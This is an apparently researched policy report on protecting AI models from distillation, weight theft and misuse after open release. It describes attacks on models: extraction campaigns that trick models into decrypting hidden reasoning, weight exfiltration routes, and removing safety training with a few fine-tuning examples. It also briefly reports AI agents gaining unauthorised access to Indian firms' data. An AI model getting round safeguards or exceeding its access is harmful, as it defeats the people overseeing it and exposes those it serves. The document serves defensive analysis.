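Other providers have reported similar activity. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, and described extraction attempts by researchers and companies around the world. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July the company counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Some operators copied encrypted reasoning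 from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt and transcribe it.

OpenAI linked a core group of these accounts to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company gave no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a test of the technique in which outside researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the method stopped working after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report. The test shows that the weakness was real, but not who exploited it or how much they got.

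### What the accused and the governments said

None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot later denied that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on another model's answers.

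American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. China has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the distillation allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

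In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. His memo told federal departments to share intelligence with American developers and help them strengthen their defences, but The Next Web noted that it was a policy statement with no binding force. A House committee had just advanced a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone over distillation.

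The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. However, some of its dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used the data in a later version, but the advisory doesn't explain this, so its list is weak evidence about what went into any particular model.

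### How much text a campaign yields

The advisory speaks of "billions of tokens" across millions of exchanges. A rough calculation for the February campaigns gives a similar result. If an average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the yield would be:

16,000,000 exchanges × 1,000 tokens = 16 billion tokens

That is about 12 billion words, or 120,000 books of 100,000 words each. An average of 500 tokens would halve the total, and long coding sessions averaging 5,000 would raise it to 80 billion tokens. At the original average of 1,000, the traffic Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would come to 151 billion tokens. All these figures probably overstate the amount of usable training text, since some requests asked Claude to grade or tidy up text that a laboratory already had. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu during ten days in June were for cleaning.

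Distillation can also work with far less data. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. At 1,000 tokens each, 5,000 answers would come to 5 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the estimate for the February campaigns.

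### What the student learns

Early experiments suggested that models trained on another model's answers picked up its style more readily than its abilities. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged these models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, and the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style without its factual accuracy.

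Results on reasoning have since been much better. In 2025 DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to improve a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. After training on worked solutions from R1, the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, it solved 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning, while outsiders who distil Claude or GPT have to extract the reasoning by trickery. The result may therefore overstate what outsiders can achieve, but it explains why they try so hard to get the reasoning.

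Most of the public evidence on copying agent skills, such as using tools and carrying out long programming tasks, comes from companies that say their models were copied. Anthropic says its research found large gains in tool use, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the laboratories' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, which also reported that the company couldn't measure them precisely. Kratsios conceded in his memo that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A student model can therefore do well on some benchmarks and still fail on work its examples didn't cover.

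No one has published a result that isolates the effect of distillation on hacking skill. Anthropic says a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about security, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic gave no measurements with it.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test case. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American government centre later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits. The timing fits Anthropic's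 explanation, but Zhipu's own researchers, training methods and data could also explain the result. A proper test would train two copies of the same student model, only one of them on the teacher's security answers, and then compare them on unfamiliar flaws.

### Why a restricted tier changes the problem

By the time of its September report, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Restricting access probably helped, because vetting makes it much harder for a proxy service to replace a banned account.

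Refusals protect a publicly available model to some extent. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cyber answers from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu could do this only because other models were good enough to teach the same skills. If the best hacking model is available only in a restricted tier, a laboratory has more reason to seek an approved account.

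The completion rates in OpenAI's test of high-risk requests, 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, give an idea of what such an account would be worth. Suppose a laboratory wants 5,000 completed answers of this kind:

- Standard access: 5,000 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 333,000 requests
- GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5,300 requests

Most of the 333,000 requests would be refused, and OpenAI would probably suspend the accounts long before all of them were sent. The 5,300 requests would look much more like ordinary work. If a firm used all 75 testers that Anthropic allows it in the Red Team tier, each would send about 70. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would need over 200,000 from each tester, which any provider should notice. Vetting is therefore a fairly good defence against large-scale copying of a model's general abilities, but a weaker one against copying a narrow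 skill.

Even an honest approved firm may keep transcripts to document a security test, and a thief who copies them gets ready-made training data from the restricted model. If the provider keeps no copies under a zero-data-retention agreement, it may not know what the stolen transcripts contained.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Much of the current effort goes into hiding the model's reasoning. Claude returns a summary of it and an encrypted reference that the API can use to look up the full version later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic has since restricted how reasoning data can move between accounts. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to expose the reasoning.

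These restrictions also hinder honest users. A tester who wants to know why the model labeled a server safe can read only a summary of its reasoning. A developer with a new account can't edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from there to see what changes.

Providers also cap usage and look for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, but a legitimate review of a large program can look similar. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Anthropic now bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, so a customer wrongly identified as one might be charged for queries that were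 never answered.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the collected data less useful. This seems risky for security work. If the system wrongly suspects a security tester, she might get a slightly wrong answer and tell her client that a vulnerable server is safe. If the system blocked her instead, she would at least know that she had no answer.

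Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's newer defences cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this in reasoning tokens, so the figure doesn't translate directly into lost ability. A 99% cut would still leave 160 million of the 16 billion tokens estimated above, more than 30 times the size of the Shanghai collection. The defences may nevertheless slow competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that they would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power would, because intermediate releases depend more on this kind of training data.

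Legal claims are harder to use. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as the Reuters investigation notes, but providers' terms can forbid it. Google says extraction violates its terms and may lead to legal action. But a contract binds only the customer who agreed to it, and that customer may be a shell company or someone using a stolen identity.

American trade-secret law might reach further, since it covers people who obtain a secret by deception, but it generally permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. So a provider would have a better case over hidden reasoning obtained through fake accounts than over ordinary answers it had sold. Either way, it would have to enforce a judgment against a company in China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers are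 also accused of training their own models on other people's work without permission. That makes them less sympathetic claimants, though it doesn't excuse the fake accounts.

### The custody functions that distillation defeats

Distillation gets around custody by training a student model on the hosted model's answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. Nothing goes missing from the host, but the student is far from an exact copy of the original.

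The provider has one advantage over a pathogen laboratory, because distillation takes thousands of requests and each one passes through the provider's system. The provider can therefore detect a campaign from its access logs if it can tell which accounts belong together. Identifying the users is harder. When Moonshot allegedly relayed its customers' requests to Anthropic, neither Moonshot nor the people asking the questions were named customers of Anthropic. One of those people, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage and believed he was using Kimi.

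Distillation most weakens a provider's ability to control transfers and withdraw access. A developer can pass an ability to a student model without the provider's permission, and the student doesn't inherit the classifiers that screened the teacher's answers. The developer can serve the student to anyone or publish its weights. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Banning that pool too would stop it from collecting more answers, but the Qwen models would keep whatever they had already learned.

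## Stolen weights, and weights held by other custodians

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and avoids both the provider's controls and the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens once the weights exist.

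### Nothing goes missing

When weights are stolen by copying, as the missile drawing was, a stock count will show nothing missing. The evidence has to come from records of other signs, such as a strange sign-in or an unusually large transfer. Those records exist only if somebody was keeping them and the intruder didn't delete them.

Recovering stolen weights is harder still. If the police find the pharmacy's 60 missing tablets in the thief's flat, they have everything he took, but if they find a drive with the weights on it, they can't tell whether he made or sold other copies. Destroying the drive helps only if it held the only stolen copy, which nobody can prove. A developer that shares several copies can hide a different mark in each, which may show whose copy leaked but doesn't recover the file. Keeping control of the weights therefore depends almost entirely on stopping the file before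 it leaves.

### Thirteen minutes or nine days

The developer's main advantage is that the file is large. Suppose a model has one trillion weights (engineers also call them parameters) and each takes up one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

The time needed to copy it out depends on the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits per second: 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
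- At 10 megabits per second: 8 trillion ÷ 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

A security team barely has time to read an alert in thirteen minutes, but in nine days it can investigate the transfer and cut the connection.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version in May 2025 and expected to tighten the limits until even an intruder deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

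A chat service could run under a fairly low limit on outgoing data because its answers are small. A 750-word answer is about 5 kilobytes, so ten million a day come to 50 gigabytes, an average of less than 5 megabits per second. At that rate, the service would take 20 days to send as much data as the one-terabyte file contains. But traffic comes in peaks, customers also request images and long documents, and a developer's own researchers need to move large files. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would disrupt it badly.

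The sceptics have a point. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, at some loss of quality, and halve the transfer time. He could also copy them slowly. At 1 megabit per second the full file would take about three months, but the transfer would be much harder to distinguish from normal traffic, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The developer therefore has to monitor the total data leaving over weeks as well as the transfer speed, and secure the building.

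### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around the main defences, for instance through a forgotten copy on a weaker server. Another four cover spying on isolated networks, getting into buildings, tampering with a supplier's products, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. The ninth, attacks specific to AI, includes distillation.

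Good protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. RAND therefore urged developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Some of its experts wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

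RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor sign-in, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
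| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from networks, except for copies in production; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It thought nobody could defend an internet-connected system against the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. This complicates any plan to license users through hosted access. A laboratory can lock a pathogen away when nobody is working with it, but a provider has to keep a working copy of the weights on machines that answer outsiders' requests all day.

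### What the laboratories claim

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a security standard it calls ASL-3, with more than 100 controls. To access the weights, an employee must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks.

The ASL-3 standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore resembles RAND's SL3 but requires less protection against insiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, an insider of this type sent them.

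Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by saying that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may have been reasonable for Opus 4, where the main worry was help with chemical and biological weapons. It is less convincing for Mythos, because state hackers could use a strong hacking model immediately. The Indian Express cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had embedded engineers in the US National Security Agency to help the agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. Other countries' agencies would presumably want the same tool.

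Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now presents some of its earlier promises as recommendations for the whole industry.

Outsiders mostly have to guess how secure other developers are. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but acknowledged that no laboratory says this publicly. If the estimate is roughly right, most laboratories could keep out opportunists but not a determined intelligence agency. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top security level into a standard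 that companies could adopt, and that the laboratories' own security teams want better protection without slower development.

### Leaks and thefts on the public record

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

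Neither case required a break-in at the developer. Meta had in effect tried to license users who held the weights themselves, and a single leak defeated the scheme. If a researcher licensed to hold a drug had committed the same breach of trust, only that researcher's supply would have reached unlicensed users.

Thieves have also taken trade secrets from AI companies. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Files like these could help a rival build better systems, but unlike someone with stolen weights, the rival would still have to train a model.

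As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer or host. The closest report is about access to a model rather than theft of its weights. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) says American officials were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If the group was using an account, Anthropic could close it.

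The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. A company may not notice a theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Weights on a cloud company's machines

Anthropic also serves Claude from machines owned by cloud companies, so the weights can have a custodian other than their developer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive American government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), this is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by the arms-export rules, and US citizens operate the machines. *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞*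 (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that customers with a GovCloud account must also pass Anthropic's vetting and meet other conditions.

Anthropic thus decides who may use the model, while Amazon runs the machines. Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires companies that host its models to match its own security. They must keep audit logs, guard against their own insiders and control who approves access to the systems that run the models. Withdrawal also seems to work when a cloud company hosts the model. After the June shutdown, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Anthropic was restoring the models on its own platforms and on cloud services, so the shutdown had presumably affected both.

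It is less clear who could decrypt the weights on a cloud company's machine. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where he posted it, pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. (The RSP is Anthropic's safety policy.) Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, and their staff can physically reach machines that run Claude. He doubted that Anthropic could stop executives at one of these companies if they decided to steal the weights. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic put the chance at roughly zero, because the theft would be a felony and could permanently damage the company.

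Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections also apply on cloud machines, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. He later pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic had added in May 2025. The argument then turned to who counts as an insider. Habryka thought Anthropic's wording could include 2,000 to 3,000 people if it covered cloud companies, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that far fewer of the partners' staff had it. He wasn't sure why the policy used broader words and said he would push for a clearer version.

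The rules for dangerous pathogens avoid this problem because they define access to include "the ability to gain possession". By that standard, a data-centre technician who could extract the weights would need individual approval, whether or not anyone had authorised him to read them. Amazon's or Google's management seem unlikely to order a theft, given what they would lose. A dishonest employee at a host is a more ordinary risk, and vetting employees individually does more to prevent it than a contract between two companies.

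The developer's position may be weaker on a classified network. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported in September that Anthropic also planned to offer Mythos in classified environments. The government would probably control the machines and the logs there. Anthropic has already fought the Defense Department over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous drones. If it objected to how an agency used a model on a classified network, it might have to rely on its contract and whatever its own cleared staff could see.

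### India's limited trials

Customers have their own reasons to distrust a host. A hosted model has to read a system's code to find flaws in it, and the model's answers describe exactly where the system is weak. Any stored copy of those answers is useful to an attacker until the flaws are fixed. Booz Allen, an American contractor, says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, held in 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Participants in Anthropic's early-access programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, by their own unaudited count.

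CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, has limited its use of Mythos. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of exposing large amounts of government and infrastructure data to a model on third-party servers, over which it had little direct control. It therefore tried the model on small datasets in controlled environments and did not let it scan sensitive systems extensively. CERT-In had also recently revealed that AI agents, which the newspaper identified as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' sensitive data.

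These limits protect India's secrets but reduce what CERT-In can learn. Anthropic says serious flaws often lie in the connections between systems, and an agency that submits one small piece at a time is likely to miss those flaws.

GovCloud's American operators may reassure an American agency but probably not an Indian one. Many governments also couldn't insist on a domestic host. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip that AI models normally run on. The US government might also cut off a foreign customer, as happened in June.

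### Sealed weights on the customer's hardware

In principle, a customer could keep its data at home without the developer giving up the weights. Confidential computing, which OpenAI's engineers have discussed as a way to protect customers' requests, would here hide the developer's weights from the customer inside a sealed area of the customer's own processor:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
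2. The customer's machine starts the approved program inside the sealed area, and the chip signs a statement that identifies the program.
3. The developer's key server checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if the program is the right one.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and answers the customer's requests from there.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for routine use in mid-2024. RAND also wanted manufacturers to develop a device that would run a model without ever releasing its weights, like the modules in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes sealed hardware and checks built into chips as a middle way between foreign hosting and open weights. He acknowledges that older hardware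 is an obstacle, checking chips on a large scale would be difficult, and the monitoring raises civil-liberties concerns.

The arrangements divide custody differently:

| Where the model runs | Who holds the keys | Who keeps the logs | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | The developer | The developer, unless it has agreed not to | The developer |
| Cloud company's machines | Depends on the contract; not public for Claude | The cloud company keeps audit logs; storage of requests depends on the terms | The developer or the cloud company |
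| Customer's machines, with sealed weights | The developer, until it sends a key into the sealed area | The customer, unless the program reports back | The developer, if the key has to be renewed |

Sealed weights would be much more exposed than weights in a guarded data centre. The customer, or a thief who takes the machine, can spend months in private trying to extract the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes breaking into protected hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electrical emissions. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks were.

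One success would also release the weights everywhere, not only at the site that failed. Suppose a developer supplied 200 customers and each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing the weights. The chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 63%:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The 0.5% figure is invented, and the risk might be far lower with good hardware. But it grows with each new customer who receives a copy of the weights, and customers of a hosted service don't receive one.

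An agency like CERT-In would also want the requests and answers to stay on its own machines, so the developer could not see misuse. The developer could have the program send out a brief alert, as Private Safety Processing does, but a customer could block it by unplugging the network cable, so the program would have to stop working when it lost contact. Withdrawing a customer's access depends on the same connection. If the key expired every 24 hours, the developer could end access within a day by not renewing it, but a network outage would also shut down an honest defender, possibly in the middle of an attack. A key that never expired would avoid that problem and suit an isolated network, but the developer could never withdraw access.

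## What can still be controlled after weights are released

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives every user the file, without the sealed hardware or expiring key that might have kept it under control. Before release, the developer chooses what the model learns and whether to publish it. Once the weights are public, the remaining controls belong to others, such as hosting sites, cloud companies and the police.

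### What a download does to custody

Suppose the engineer downloads Apertus 1.5, a pair of models built by a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The larger model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 132 gigabytes (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes about 18 minutes. She can then copy the file for ten colleagues without the developers knowing.

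| Function | What the developer can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping others out | Refuse people at its own download page | Stop anyone with a copy from sharing it |
| Identifying users | Record who downloads from that page | Learn who runs the model, or who got a copy elsewhere |
| Accounting for the item | Count official downloads | Count copies, or see requests and answers |
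| Controlling transfers | Attach terms to the file | Enforce them against people it can't find |
| Withdrawing or recovering it | Take down the page and publish a safer version | Make old copies stop working |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept most of these losses. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI (Zhipu), which published the weights of GLM-5.3, so one of the two partners has a commercial interest in open release. Their general framework for risky models relies on checking users' identities, filtering requests and overseeing how customers deploy the model, none of which a developer can do for a copy on somebody else's machine. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses certain danger lines. If developers discover the danger only after publication, under the framework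 they can rely only on whatever the wider world can do to adapt.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the benefits of releasing weights, which are wider access, easier customisation and local use, alongside the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use. The benefits and the loss of control both follow from the user having a copy of the weights.

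### Refusals are easy to remove

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so downloaded copies keep the refusals. But someone who wants to remove them can do so quickly. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove current safeguards in a few minutes.

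An attacker doesn't have to write the training examples, because the model can produce them when prompted. Ordinary users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it on harmless data. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

The $0.20 attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so Gomes argues that restricting downloads does not address the real weakness. The argument is only partly convincing, since a host can still delete the altered model.

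Xu and colleagues designed Apertus on the assumption that somebody would remove its refusals. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in one stage of its training teach the model to refuse for safety reasons. In tests, the smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests and 31.5% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is that the models aren't very capable.

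Before release, some developers made versions of their models without refusals and gave them to outside testers. OpenAI went further in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible at biology and at hacking contests, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses, but it measures only what one team could achieve by the release date, and an attacker can try again years later with better methods.

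### Gated downloads

The official Apertus download on Hugging Face requires users to accept an acceptable-use policy. Hugging Face records their agreement, and the developers can then send them updates. But the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them, so a user who downloads them can legally give a copy to someone who has never seen the policy.

A record of who downloaded the weights is still useful. If the developers find a flaw, they know whom to warn, and a downloader who breaks the rules can't easily claim ignorance of them. However, the record can't stop downloaders from making as many copies of the weights as they like.

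A developer could instead approve each person before they download the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA before it leaked. Stricter vetting of fewer people might have delayed the leak, but preventing it would still have required every approved user to guard the file as carefully as Meta did.

Licence terms don't restore the control lost when weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A company with a reputation and assets to protect will probably obey such terms, but a foreign army has little reason to.

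Access gates work better before the weights are published. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through an API, and published the weights in August 2026 after finishing its safety tests. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights. In the weeks before publication, Z.AI had the same control as any other host, and defenders had a chance to fix those weaknesses.

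### Hosting sites

Most people get open weights from a few convenient websites. Hugging Face alone held more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes. Such a site can check identities, require users to accept terms, and remove models tuned for crime. With the developer no longer involved, Tse and colleagues see these platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring.

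The sites have most trouble catching altered copies. Developers and hobbyists often retrain models, merge them or compress them to run on cheaper machines, then upload the results under new names, often without the original's restrictions. A site that blocks a file by its digital fingerprint will miss a version in which even one weight has changed. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights and to hide marks that survive some changes, but a determined person can defeat both.

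Removal also can't reach file-sharing networks, where a criminal group needs to find only one copy.

Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access to them. Such a company has the same controls over its customers as any other host. But a user it rejects can go to a competitor that offers the same model with looser rules, whereas a user Anthropic rejects can't get Mythos from another seller without Anthropic's agreement.

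### Rented computers

Large models need expensive hardware, so an attacker with the weights may still have to rent some. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from the summer of 2026, has more than 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes:

2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, so at least 15 chips

Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to eight chips, which usually fit in one server. A well-funded gang could afford that, but few individuals would buy it. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers.

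Cloud companies can ask who is renting their chips, refuse suspicious customers and help the police after any misuse. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres will provide some of this information. But a company can know who its customer is without knowing which model the customer is running or what the model is doing. It sees the payment, the machines and the network traffic, but it normally doesn't read what is in the rented machines' memory, and honest customers wouldn't want it to.

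Smaller models don't need the cloud, because free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed versions on home computers. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If the cost of running today's hacking models falls similarly, more attackers will be able to use their own hardware, and a cloud check that works this year will cover fewer of them in two years.

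People also evade controls on chips. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes wants chips to limit the computing power available to programs without proof of approval. That might eventually extend control to privately owned machines, but not to the millions of chips already in use.

### Punishing misuse

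Breaking into computers is a crime whichever tool the intruder uses. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows sentences of up to ten years for a serious first offence, and prosecutors do not have to prove where the weights came from. Releasing weights affects this control less than any other on paper, but makes it harder to enforce, because investigators lose the account details, payment records and transcripts that a host might have given them. They still have the traces the intruder left in the victim's network.

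Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers suppliers. Someone who supplies a tool believing it is likely to help commit a computer crime can go to prison for up to two years. That could apply to a person who removes a model's refusals and advertises the model to hackers. The law would be harder to apply to the original developer, since most people use a general-purpose model to write emails and ordinary software.

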